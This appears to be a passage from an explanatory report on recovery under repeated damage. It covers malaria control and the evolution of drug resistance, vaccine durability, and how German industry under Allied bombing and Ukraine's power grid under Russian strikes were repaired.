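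Malaria funding was $3.9 billion in 2024, less than half of the target, and donors made abrupt cuts in 2025. At least 21 countries have since cancelled or reduced important malaria work, according to allAfrica's *Why Stronger Surveillance Is the Key to the Future of Malaria Control*. Some of the cuts were to surveillance, the part of the programme that failed in Sri Lanka. African heads of state warned in February 2026 that a 30% fall in funding could cause 146 million extra cases and 397,000 extra deaths by 2030, as Zawya's *Declining funding undermines Africa’s vision to eliminate malaria* reports. These figures are projections from a group campaigning for more money. The latest global count covers 2024, so it does not include any effects of the 2025 cuts.

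Polio is closer to eradication. Vaccination has ended two of the three wild types of the virus, but type 1 remains. According to Health Policy Watch, WHO told governments at the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that eradication was near, though the virus had resurged in places that are at war or hard to reach, such as northern Yemen. The campaign to eradicate Guinea worm, a parasite people catch from drinking water, is also unfinished after decades.

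In Malawi, reported malaria cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. According to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026), the head of the national programme credited public awareness campaigns and the mosquito nets that the country distributed in 2024 and 2025. Nets need replacing every few years, so the decline will last only if somebody pays for the next distribution.

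## Living with pathogens that evolve against drugs and vaccines

Most countries with malaria hold it at some level with nets, insecticides and drugs, without eliminating it or losing control of it altogether. But the parasites and mosquitoes gradually evolve resistance to the drugs and insecticides. Recovery in such a country means keeping the disease low enough for people to live ordinary lives and replacing each countermeasure before it stops working.

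### The level at which an infection settles

An infection is endemic when it persists in a population without new cases from outside. This requires an R₀ above 1 and a supply of people to infect, such as newborns or people whose immunity has faded.

The simplest case is an infection that leaves no immunity, so that everyone either has it or can catch it. Let R be the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody else had the disease, given the control measures in force, and let I be the share of people infected. Contact with someone who already has the infection produces no new case, so each case leads to R × (1 − I) others. The infection spreads while that number is above 1 and declines while it is below 1, so it settles where

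I = 1 − 1/R

This is the same expression as the critical share of immune people, because the infection cannot use an infected person any more than an immune one. For a disease with an R₀ of 5, it gives these levels:

| Control measures cut transmission by | R | Share infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 80% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 60% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 80% | 1 | 0% |

A government in effect chooses a row of the table, and it has to keep up the effort to stay there. Halving transmission lowers the infected share only from 80% to 60%, whereas going from a 70% cut to a 75% cut lowers it from 33% to 20%. So a slight loss of drug effectiveness does the most harm in a country that has controlled transmission well.

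Where infection leaves lasting immunity, as with measles, the number of infections depends on the number of births. In a city with 20,000 births a year, a disease with an R₀ of 15 infects about 18,700 people a year, since nearly every child eventually catches it. Vaccinating half the newborns cuts that to about 8,700. These are long-run averages, and actual infections come in waves and vary by season.

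Recent aid cuts make any such level harder to maintain in Africa, where official development aid for health fell 70% in four years, according to the African Leaders Malaria Alliance, as reported by Zawya.

### How a drug selects for resistance

How fast resistant parasites take over depends on how much better they spread than sensitive ones while people are using the drug. If a resistant strain causes eˢ new infections for every one that a sensitive strain causes, the ratio of resistant to sensitive infections grows by that factor in each generation, meaning the time from one infection to the next. This ratio is the odds that an infection is resistant. After t generations,

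odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(st)

With s = 0.1, the resistant strain causes about 10.5% more infections than the sensitive one in each generation. If 0.1% of infections are resistant at the start, the odds of resistance are 1 to 999, and they have to grow 999-fold for half of infections to be resistant. Since e^6.9 is about 999, that takes 69 generations, or about 11½ years at two months per generation. If s is 0.05, it takes 138 generations, or about 23 years.

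Resistance stays rare for most of that time. With s = 0.1, the resistant share reaches 1% after 23 generations and 5% after 40, then 50% after only 29 more. Health officials often act on a 5% threshold. According to *Spatial surveillance of Plasmodium falciparum Kelch 13 mutations reveals High-Frequency A675V*, WHO suspects resistance to artemisinin, the basis of current malaria treatment, where more than 5% of parasites carry marker mutations. Officials who wait for that figure before planning a replacement have used more than half of the time before resistance reaches 50%.

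### Making a drug last

| Method | How it slows resistance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Combination therapy: each patient takes several drugs | A parasite has to resist all of them at once | If one drug fails, the others must work alone |
| Mosaic: different patients take different drugs | Resistance to a drug helps only in patients who take it | It needs several good drugs at the same time |
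| Rotation: everyone changes drug every few years | Resistance to the resting drug may decline | It may not decline |
| Lower use | The resistant strain's advantage shrinks | Some people who need treatment may miss it |
| Reserve: doctors hold back a new drug | Parasites do not meet it | Patients go without it in the meantime |

Combination therapy has the strongest logic. Suppose, for illustration, that one parasite in a billion can survive drug A and one in a billion can survive drug B. A patient with a trillion parasites then carries about 1,000 that can survive each drug, so neither drug alone would kill them all. Only one parasite in a billion billion can survive both, so the chance that this patient carries one is about one in a million. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) credit combinations with improving results for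 patients with HIV and tuberculosis, provided that the patients take all their medicine.

Giving different patients different drugs (a mosaic) or alternating drugs over time (rotation) preserves the drugs longer than using them one after another only if resistance has a fitness cost, meaning that resistant parasites spread less well than sensitive ones where the drug is absent. If half the patients take drug A and half take B, the advantage of resisting A falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and each drug lasts 138 generations instead of 69. But a country that used A until it failed and then switched to B would also get 69 + 69 = 138 generations. With a fitness cost of 0.03, the average advantage under the mosaic falls to 0.035, and both drugs last about 197 generations. Alternating the drugs for equal periods gives the same average.

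Keeping a drug in reserve is possible only if a new drug is available. Global Health EDCTP3, a European research funder, announced €39 million in August 2026 for work that includes new antimalarial compounds (*Four new projects to accelerate the next generation of antimalarial drugs*, 2026).

### The dispute over aggressive treatment

Doctors have long advised treating infections with high doses and finishing the course, since killing microbes quickly leaves fewer that could mutate and become resistant. Read, Day and Huijben (2011), in *The evolution of drug resistance and the curious orthodoxy of aggressive chemotherapy*, argued that this advice has poor theoretical and empirical support for a broad range of diseases. They argued that when resistant microbes are already in the patient, a high dose kills the sensitive strains that compete with them, leaving the resistant strain to multiply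 alone.

In *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) tested whether less aggressive drug treatment limits the spread of resistance in laboratory mice with rodent malaria. Less aggressive regimens cut the probability that resistant parasites would pass to a new host more than 150-fold without making the mice sicker, though rodent malaria differs from human malaria in many ways.

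HIV provides the best evidence for strong treatment. Strong drug combinations hold back resistance in patients who take them strictly, but resistance emerges quickly when patients lapse. Kennedy and Read also cite experiments in which larger microbe populations were more likely to evolve resistance under treatment, which favours killing microbes early.

In *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, Day and Read (2016), two of the original critics, later set out when each side is right. They modelled two effects of a higher dose together, since it reduces new mutations but frees existing resistant strains from competition. The risk of resistance therefore typically rises with the dose and then falls. In that case the worst dose is in the middle, and the best is either the highest that patients can tolerate or the lowest that still cures them.

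Whether strong or light treatment is better depends heavily on how many patients already carry resistant microbes. Suppose, with invented figures, that resistance arises and spreads from 1 in 10,000 patients without resistant microbes on a strong regimen and from 1 in 100 on a light one. Among patients who already carry resistant microbes, it spreads from 90% on the strong regimen and 10% on the light one. The strong regimen then produces less resistance overall if fewer than about 1.2% of patients are carriers, and the light one produces less above that level. Aggressive treatment would therefore be sensible for a new drug, when few patients carry resistance, and more doubtful for an old one. *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* gives another reason for lighter treatment, which applies where the drug itself speeds up the appearance of resistance.

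The mouse experiments do not show that patients can safely stop a prescribed course when they feel better, because researchers designed and monitored the lighter regimens. For human malaria, the practical response to resistance has been to add drugs.

### Artemisinin in Africa

Artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs) pair a fast-acting artemisinin drug with a partner drug that stays in the blood longer. They replaced chloroquine and another older treatment after both failed. Artemether–lumefantrine makes up 85% of ACT purchases, according to *High prevalence and emerging positive association of kelch13 R622I and HRP2-based RDT*.

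Researchers found malaria parasites with partial resistance to artemisinin in western Cambodia in 2008. The drug clears these parasites more slowly, but patients usually still recover if the partner drug given with it works. The danger is that slower clearance leaves more parasites for the partner drug to kill on its own. In Southeast Asia, resistance to partner drugs was already present or soon followed, and by 2016 treatment failure rates had reached 50% in some places.

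Africa now has its own mutations in the same parasite gene, *kelch13*. In *Mapping the prevalence of molecular markers of Plasmodium falciparum artemisinin partial resistance*, Wernsman Young, Meier-Scherling and colleagues (2025) combined 3,806 surveys from 47 African countries and modelled how common the mutations were between survey sites. They estimated that by 2024 the mutations had reached 26% of parasites in northern Uganda and 39% in northern Rwanda. The area where they were confident that more than 5% of parasites carried such mutations grew from about 5,900 square kilometres in 2013 to 189,000 in 2024.

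Their figures for one mutation, 675V, illustrate the odds formula. In Rwanda's Western Province, its prevalence rose from 1.55% in 2012 to 29.1% in 2024. The odds grew about 26-fold in those twelve years, or about 31% a year (s = 0.27 per year). At that rate, 675V would be in half of infections by about 2027. But the 2024 estimate alone has a plausible range of 8% to 59%, so the date could be wrong by many years. Other resistant strains are also competing with 675V for the same patients.

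The surveys have large gaps. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Drug and diagnostic resistance threatens global malaria progress* lists four countries with confirmed partial resistance (Eritrea, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda) and four with suspected resistance (Ethiopia, Namibia, Sudan and Zambia). Kenya is on neither list, but researchers have since found the 675V mutation at high frequency in Baringo, in the west of the country. In Ethiopia, a nationwide survey found widespread resistance markers, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (2026).

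Evidence that treatment is failing is more mixed. *Spatio-temporal trends of artemisinin-based combination therapy efficacy from 2010 to 2024* pooled trials of artemether–lumefantrine with 17,341 participants. Cure rates after 28 days ranged from 91% to 100% in trials up to 2014, and from 74% (in Burkina Faso in 2018) to 100% in later ones. According to *Spatio-temporal trends of the prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum antimalarial drug resistance markers*, *kelch13* mutations have remained rare in West Africa, so artemisinin resistance probably does not explain the Burkina Faso result. Mutations are more closely linked to treatment response in Uganda, where *Efficacies of artemether–lumefantrine* (2025) reports a trial of four ACTs in children at three sites. Parasites with the 675V or 469Y mutation took significantly longer to clear. The findings suggest that artemether–lumefantrine may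 no longer be an adequate first choice there, according to European Medical Journal's *First-Line Malaria Treatment Faces Growing Resistance Threat*.

One response to drug-resistant malaria is to add a third drug to artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs). A University of Oxford research unit tested two triple combinations in nearly 2,700 patients and found them as safe and effective overall as current ACTs. In Cambodia, where nearly all infections were artemisinin-resistant, adding amodiaquine to artemether–lumefantrine cured more patients. The trial could not show that three drugs delay resistance, and that claim is based on modelling. A trial of the three drugs in a single product began in September 2025 and is planned to include 1,680 participants, according to the university's *A Study to Find Out if a Combination of 3 Medicines*.

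The other answer is to replace artemisinin. GanLum combines a new compound, ganaplacide, with a new formulation of lumefantrine. Its phase 3 trial enrolled 1,688 patients in 12 African countries (EDCTP, *KALUMA trial confirms safety and efficacy of next-generation malaria therapy*). Novartis, its manufacturer, reported a cure rate of 97.4%, compared with 94.0% for standard treatment (Sharma, 2025, *Novartis declares positive results from phase III study for new malaria treatment*). Most African patients with malaria already take lumefantrine, so ganaplacide is the only one of the two drugs that is new to the parasites. At the announcement in November 2025, GanLum's developers hoped to have it in countries within 12 to 18 months (Health Policy Watch, *New malaria drug candidate exceeds cure rate for standard ACTs*).

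### Why vaccines last longer than drugs

Six years after doctors began using penicillin, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples in British hospitals were resistant to it, but smallpox never produced a strain that could spread among vaccinated people. Across many diseases, pathogens evolve resistance to drugs more readily than to vaccines, and Kennedy and Read give two reasons for this.

The first difference between drugs and vaccines is timing. Patients usually start a drug after they fall ill, when the microbes are already numerous, varied and spreading to other people. A vaccine acts at the start of an infection, when there are few microbes. In animal experiments, vaccination cut the peak amount of measles virus at least 1,000-fold and that of tuberculosis bacteria between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. Timing also matters when the drug is the same. The HIV drug zidovudine routinely led to resistance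 when given alone to people with established infections, but health workers who took it just after exposure had a fivefold lower risk of infection.

The second reason is that a drug often blocks only one step in a microbe's chemistry, while a vaccine prompts the body to attack many sites at once. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A vaccinated population therefore resembles one in which each patient takes several drugs at once and different patients take different combinations.

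Known vaccine failures have involved vaccines that let the pathogen keep spreading or that direct immunity at few targets. Vaccines against Marek's disease in chickens prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and it evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. The hepatitis B vaccine directs almost all protection at one site of nine amino acids, and a single mutation can change that site enough for the virus to escape. Newer whooping cough vaccines contain fewer targets than the old ones, and strains without one of those targets have become more common.

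One objection is that vaccines exist mainly for microbes that were easy to vaccinate against. Vaccines against HIV, hepatitis C and malaria have been very difficult to develop because these pathogens vary so much. Kennedy and Read accept that this bias may exist, but suggest that it would work through the same two mechanisms. They also exclude cases in which strains the vaccine never targeted replace those it suppresses, although health officials would still have to deal with the resulting infections.

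*Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (2020) proposed using samples from vaccine trials to judge which COVID-19 vaccines the virus was likely to evolve resistance to. Variants later infected vaccinated people readily, although protection against severe illness held up better. Many of the vaccines targeted one viral protein and did not reliably stop transmission, which fits the paper's argument that such vaccines are more prone to resistance. But immunity from infection was also spreading and favoured many of the same mutations, so vaccination was not the only cause.

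### Updating the influenza vaccine

Influenza would evolve away from its vaccine even if nobody took it, because immunity from past infections favours new variants. Health agencies treat this evolution as routine, and WHO convenes experts every February to choose vaccine strains for the next northern winter and every September for the next southern winter (WHO, *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*, 2026).

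The strains in the influenza vaccine change at different rates. In February 2026, WHO kept the H1N1 strain from its September 2025 list and replaced the other two, an H3N2 strain from 2024 and an influenza B strain from 2021.

The weak point of flu vaccination is the delay between choosing strains and vaccinating people. WHO chose the strains for the 2025–26 northern winter in February 2025. A new branch of H3N2 called subclade K emerged that August, spread rapidly and brought an early flu season, according to ReachMD, a medical education site. However, nobody has recorded the B/Yamagata lineage of flu since March 2020, and WHO now recommends vaccines with three strains instead of four.

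### What evolution cannot do

The most common rapid tests for malaria detect a protein called HRP2, so they can miss parasites that have lost the gene for it. The New Indian Express' *WHO approves first malaria drug for newborns* reports that tests missed up to 80% of cases in parts of the Horn of Africa. In northern Ethiopia, researchers increasingly find the artemisinin-resistance mutation 622I in parasites that the tests miss.

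By chance, some parasites lost the gene for the protein that earlier tests detect. They escaped diagnosis and treatment more often and left more descendants. Parasites cannot change their behaviour in response to being sampled, so a well-designed survey gives a fair picture of them. In April 2026 WHO approved three tests that detect a different protein. Parasites could not have adapted to this decision in advance, and they cannot easily lose that protein.

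Evolution cannot plan ahead. If a pathogen needs two mutations to survive a treatment and neither helps alone, selection does not favor the first just because it might be useful later. For the same reason, a drug held in reserve usually stays effective, unless resistance to a similar drug also protects against it.

Resistance also often puts a pathogen at a disadvantage when the drug is not in use. The chloroquine resistance marker *crt* 76T was once common across East, Central and West Africa. Wernsman Young and colleagues now find it at high prevalence only in the Horn of Africa, where doctors still use chloroquine against another species of malaria parasite. Its decline elsewhere suggests that the mutation harms the parasite when the drug is absent. A second marker, *mdr1* 86Y, has also become less common, but the older form of that gene is linked to tolerance of lumefantrine, so the use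 of this newer drug may have driven the change. Further mutations can also offset the disadvantage of resistance, so a health ministry that wants to bring back an old drug has to test the local parasites first.

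## Repair under repeated attack: German industry and Ukraine's power system

Unlike a malaria parasite, an air force can photograph a repaired factory and bomb it again. In the formula introduced earlier, the share of function that keeps working settles at the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair and damage rates, so defenders try to repair faster and attackers try to destroy faster. The best records of such contests come from Germany in 1943–45 and Ukraine since 2022.

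In November 1944 the American Secretary of War set up a commission to find out what bombing had done to Germany. Its report, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), draws on factory records and interviews with surviving German leaders, collected by more than a thousand staff who followed the Allied armies. The commission was judging its own country's campaign, so the factory records deserve more trust than its verdicts on which raids mattered most.

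### Schweinfurt: four months to recover

Ball bearings let the moving parts of machines turn with little friction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt* reports that a typical aircraft engine used more than 1,000 bearings and an 88 mm anti-aircraft gun used 47. Plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt provided about half of Germany's supply, so Allied planners hoped to slow the whole war economy by wrecking them.

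On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and the town's output in September fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 36 aircraft. On 14 October they sent 228 bombers and lost 62, with another 138 damaged. At that loss rate, a crew would have had about a 28% chance of surviving four missions. American commanders stopped sending bombers that deep into Germany without fighter escorts, and nobody attacked Schweinfurt again for four months. According to the aviation writer John T. Correll, Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's night bombers, had firmly opposed bombing the town.

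The German government used the interval to give one official unlimited priority for workers and materials, move part of the production elsewhere, and have engineers redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearings. Factories drew on large stocks in the meantime. The bombs had damaged the buildings far more than the machine tools inside them. Despite further raids, output was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. The Allies had dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on the industry, less than half of one per cent of the total for the air war.

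Schweinfurt therefore suffered a few large shocks with long gaps between them, a pattern close to the single shock that phase models assume. The town also held stocks, which the formula leaves out, so a fall in output did not necessarily mean a fall in supply. German industry also had a lot of spare capacity, since much of it ran only one shift a day and owned more machines than it used.

Aircraft factories recovered in a similar way, but this helped Germany less. In the last week of February 1944 the Americans dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January, and 39,807 over the year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. But by spring the air force was no longer an effective opponent, because the bombers now had long-range escorts with orders to seek out German fighters, and Germany could not replace experienced pilots as quickly as aeroplanes.

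### Leuna: 22 raids in eleven months

Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel from coal in 13 synthetic oil plants. The Allies began bombing these plants in May 1944 and attacked them again as soon as they were working. Output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Edmund Geilenberg, whom the government put in charge of repairs, used as many as 350,000 men to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants and to dig underground replacements.

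The largest plant was Leuna, near Leipzig. The Survey reconstructed its output from plant records and interviews with its officials.

| Raids on Leuna | Production restarted | Output reached before the next heavy raids |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | About 10 days later | Partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | Three days later | 35% on 27 July |
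| Seven raids, 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28% by 20 November, despite a small raid on 2 November |
| Six heavy raids, November and December | Output continued at a low level | 15% in January |

Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. To keep it that low, the Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties in 22 attacks and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs. CIOS, an Allied intelligence committee that inspected captured plants, put Leuna's peak output at 600,000 tons of liquid products a year. On that basis, Germany lost about 500,000 tons of output over eleven months, or about 27 tons for each ton of bombs.

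An average of 9% implies that the damage rate was about ten times the repair rate, but the table shows that repair slowed as the campaign went on. In July, counting from each raid, Leuna's crews regained half of the missing capacity about every eleven days. Between 7 October and 20 November, the pace was closer to half every three months. The plant was raided twenty-two times in eleven months, or twice a month. If each raid had stopped it completely and the crews had kept up their July pace, the formula would give an average of nearly 50%. This is a rough figure, because the raids came at uneven intervals and some of them missed, but it suggests that slower repair accounted for much of the lost output. The crews may have slowed because they had run out of spare parts or had patched machinery that needed replacing.

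The Survey records a saying among the workers: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again."

The raids also made later raids easier. The synthetic oil plants produced much of Germany's nitrogen, which its explosives factories needed, and monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. Anti-aircraft crews ran short of shells and had orders to fire only at planes attacking the sites they guarded. Fuel shortages further shortened pilot training. In Germany, then, the damage rate rose as less of the system worked, whereas the formula treats the two as independent.

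### Railways and the argument about what worked

The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow. Heavy raids on marshalling yards, bridges and lines began in September 1944. Canal traffic stopped the same month between central Germany and the Ruhr, the country's main coal and steel region.

| Week | Railway wagons loaded in Germany |
|---|---|
| Ending 19 August 1944 | About 900,000 |
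| Last of October 1944 | 700,000 |
| Ending 23 December 1944 | 550,000 |
| Ending 3 March 1945 | 214,000 |

Coal made up about 40% of rail traffic and fuelled the locomotives as well as the factories. The railway's coal stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February, and in parts of southern Germany engines stood idle for lack of coal. The simple formula omits this tipping point, which arose because the railway needed its own trains to deliver their fuel.

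Alfred Mierzejewski reached a similar verdict in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944–1945* (1988), arguing that the raids on marshalling yards brought down industry by stopping the distribution of coal. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), gives more credit to earlier British raids on the Ruhr, which he argues halted the growth of German arms production for months in 1943. The Survey played down the city raids before autumn 1944, but its own records show that Ruhr steel output fell by about 10% during the 1943 attacks and did not fully recover that year. Richard Overy has stressed that Germany also kept guns, aircraft and crews at home to defend itself, an effect that factory output does not measure. Nobody can separate these effects cleanly for the last months, when Germany was also losing territory. Lost territory accounted for almost a third of the fall in monthly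 steel output between July and December 1944.

### What dispersal and hardening bought

Splitting a factory into small units makes each one a poor target, and in early 1944 this dispersal did more than anything else to keep aircraft production going. But machines cannot run while they are being moved. Monthly deliveries of Germany's standard fighter, the Messerschmitt 109, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, and the Survey attributed the fall partly to dispersal, alongside bomb damage and bad weather. Once dispersed, the workshops depended on trains to bring parts together, so raids on the railways disrupted them more than they would have disrupted a single large factory. Synthetic oil plants were too complex to split up easily.

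The 12-foot concrete roofs of the German submarine pens withstood Allied bombs in the raids of late 1942 and early 1943, but much heavier British bombs broke through some pen roofs in 1944 and 1945. Public bunkers could withstand a direct hit but held only about eight million people, and many of those who sheltered in basements died there.

Germany's programmes to disperse its industry and move it underground were still incomplete when the war ended. A report in French held by the Arolsen Archives describes Geilenberg's plan to build new oil works underground or spread them over wide areas, using simple parts, so that one raid could not destroy everything. The Combined Intelligence Objectives Subcommittee counted about 13 types of planned underground plant. Ten works in Württemberg were to extract oil from shale. The SS supplied concentration camp prisoners to build them, and thousands of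 the prisoners died.

### Cities after the bombing stopped

By 1945, air raids had destroyed or badly damaged about 20% of German homes, and about 40% in some 50 main target cities, leaving about 7.5 million people homeless. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein used similar destruction in Japan to study whether such a shock permanently changes the relative sizes of a country's cities. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), they found that most bombed Japanese cities had regained their earlier rank by size within about 15 years. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their pre-war growth trends, although Hiroshima took longer.

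Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm repeated the analysis for Germany in 2004. They found that bombing had a temporary effect on city growth in West Germany but not in East Germany, and thought the different economic systems were the most likely reason. Both studies measured population, so a city could recover in their data by gaining many new residents, as Futaba, near Fukushima, has begun to do. The figures do not show whether the people who had lost their homes were better off.

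In 1944, Leuna's repair crews worked fast and had priority for labor and materials, but the plant averaged 9% of capacity under repeated bombing. West German cities had no such priority and went through years of shortage after the war, but they recovered because the bombing had stopped.

### Ukraine's power stations

The Allies never made German power stations a main target, partly because they believed the grid could move electricity between regions. The Survey concluded that this was a mistake. Destroying 45 of the larger stations would have removed almost 40% of Germany's capacity, and secret minutes show that German officials feared the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was.

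Russian planners know Ukraine's power grid in detail because it dates from the Soviet period. An energy review from the Razumkov Centre (2026), a think tank in Kyiv, lists this knowledge and Ukraine's limited air defence among the reasons for the heavy damage. On 9 January 2026, Ukraine intercepted only 2 of 18 ballistic missiles. By February, Russia had struck the energy system 5,796 times, according to a study summarised in UA.NEWS's *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*.

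The figures below are in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figures come from *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*, the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has restored nearly half of the power generation Russia wiped out* (2026), and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Date | Generating capacity available |
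|---|---|
| Before February 2022 | About 38 GW that operators could call on at will |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | About a third of that |
| Before the winter of 2025–26, after repairs | 17.6 GW |
| January 2026 | About 11 GW, with peak demand of 18 GW |

Repair could not restore all of the missing capacity, because Russian troops have held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, since March 2022.

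From October 2025 to early March 2026, Russian strikes damaged more than 9 GW of generating capacity at thermal, combined heat and power, and hydroelectric plants, and crews had partly restored 3.5 GW of it, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). On average, the plants lost about 1.8 GW each month and regained 0.7 GW. Blackouts in Kyiv lasted up to 14 to 16 hours, according to The Star's *Ukraine will face summer power shortages after Russian attacks, think tank says* (2026).

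By 4 April more than 14,000 workers had rebuilt 4 GW. The Kyiv Independent reported that 85% of generation at thermal power plants and 66% at hydroelectric plants was back. This suggests that most of the remaining gap was at combined heat and power plants, which also heat city homes. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, described a race to repair or replace these plants before the cold returned.

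In June the government aimed to restore 6.2 of the 9 GW before the next heating season, according to Delo.ua's *Ukraine must restore 6.2 GW of damaged generation before the heating season*. But the strikes resumed in force in the autumn. *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that Kyiv's mayor called the city's generating capacity "destroyed", despite the repairs since the previous winter. Olena Pavlenko, who heads the Kyiv energy think tank DiXi Group, assumed that most of the city's combined plants were fully destroyed again. The authorities keep the extent of the damage secret, so outsiders cannot check how much of the 6.2 GW they restored.

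### Attacks on the grid between the power stations

Russia has increasingly turned from attacking power stations to attacking the network that connects them. Hindustan Times' *Ukraine’s power grid is struggling under Russia’s blitz* reported that in the winter of 2025–26 Russia mainly targeted Ukraine's 3,500 substations, which change the voltage of electricity and pass it on, because the power plants had better air defences. By October 2026 Russian forces were also hitting high-voltage lines, according to the grid operator Ukrenergo.

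Damage to the network reduces supply even from undamaged plants. Ukraine's three working nuclear stations provide more than 55% of its electricity, and earlier strikes on lines and substations forced them to cut output, as Verkkouutiset's *Nuclear plants cut output because of bombing in Ukraine* reported. On 7 November 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, but that Kyiv and other northern, eastern and central regions were still short of power because of network damage, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. German industry had a similar problem in 1945, when the Ruhr still had coal but the trains could not carry it.

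Crews can repair power networks faster than power stations. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy resilience, IEA says* credits rapid repair teams, spare parts stored in advance and modular replacements with restoring substations and lines within days rather than months. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private power company, reconnected nearly 8 million households in November 2026, its highest monthly total of the war, according to UA.NEWS's *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those were in the Odesa region, which had only about 2.4 million people before the war, so the total must count many homes several times. Like the vaccination totals in the early smallpox campaign, it measures effort and is a poor guide to how many people have power.

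### Spare parts, concrete, generators and imports

Repairs depend on equipment that takes a long time to make. *Request for help from the embassy January 2026*, published by Finland's Ostrobothnia Chamber of Commerce (2026), put emergency needs at about €1.016 billion and warned that the list kept changing because the damage was continuous. Kyiv's combined plants date from the 1970s and 1980s, and parts for them are running low. Crews must wait for military permission before they start, and air-raid alerts can interrupt them for hours. People interviewed for the study that counted the strikes estimated that critical facilities were short of 25% to 30% of their staff.

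Physical protection reduces the damage from each strike. The IEA describes two levels in use, a lighter one of gabions (wire cages filled with stone), sandbags and anti-drone netting, and a heavier one of reinforced concrete around important equipment. Concrete is expensive and slow to build, and neither level replaces air defence.

Ukraine has also begun to disperse its generation. Small gas turbines, solar panels and batteries are harder to knock out all at once and easier to restore, and if parts of the network can run independently, a failure in one area need not spread. According to Odessa Journal's *In Ukraine, one-third of the generation capacity damaged by Russian attacks*, Ukraine had added about 0.9 gigawatts (GW) of such capacity by March 2026. That was about a tenth of what the winter's strikes had damaged. DiXi Group expected more than 1.5 GW of new decentralised capacity during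 2026. Pavlenko did not think small generators would cover Kyiv's needs, and a former head of Ukrenergo called the programme for new generation a failure in practice, according to Bondarenko's *Records but no stability* (2026).

Small equipment does more to protect essential services than to fill the national power shortage. *Ukraine* (2026), from the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that the European Union has sent nearly 10,000 generators since 2022, with hospitals and shelters among the priorities, and has moved a thermal power station from Lithuania. In Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, one pensioner kept her boiler running for about six hours at a time on a 15-kilogram battery. Publishing a timetable of predictable cuts also helps, because people can cook, wash and charge their phones beforehand.

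Imports from Europe can fill part of the remaining gap. Ukraine raised its import capacity from 1.7 to 2.45 GW, but imports averaged only about 0.78 GW until 17 January 2026, when the authorities raised the maximum wholesale price. Imports then rose above 1.7 GW, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter*. However, the lines inside Ukraine are too weak to carry all the power that can cross the border to the east of the country.

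This outside help is the largest difference from Germany, whose repair crews increasingly had to rely on what was left of the economy they were repairing. Russian missiles damage Ukraine's power stations but not the European factories that make its transformers. Some repair can therefore continue even when much of the system has no power, which makes the collapse to zero that is possible under the earlier formula less likely.

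It does not prevent shortages. UA.NEWS's *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026) gives DiXi Group's forecasts for November 2026 to March 2027:

| Scenario | Largest shortfall | Hours with a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate weather, no major new damage | 2.57 GW | 290 (8%) |
| Heavier attacks and new damage | 5.67 GW | 2,464 (68%) |
| New damage and three days of cold down to −20°C | 6.67 GW | Not given |

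Kyiv and part of the surrounding region had emergency power cuts on 2 December. The gap between the first two rows is the effect of further attacks, and it is far larger than Ukraine could close by the spring with new small generators.

### A bill that keeps growing

The government of Ukraine, the World Bank, the European Union and the United Nations jointly publish a running estimate of the destruction. United Nations in Ukraine's *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage* summarises the fifth edition, which covers the war up to 31 December 2025. That edition estimates direct damage at $195.1 billion, twice the first edition's $97.4 billion. It estimates that recovery and reconstruction would cost $587.7 billion over ten years, almost three times Ukraine's output in 2025.

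Energy accounts for $90.6 billion of this, 34% more than in the previous edition, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine. That increase of about $23 billion is larger than the rise in direct damage across the whole country, which was about $19 billion. The energy figure covers modernisation as well as repair, so it does not change in proportion to the damage.

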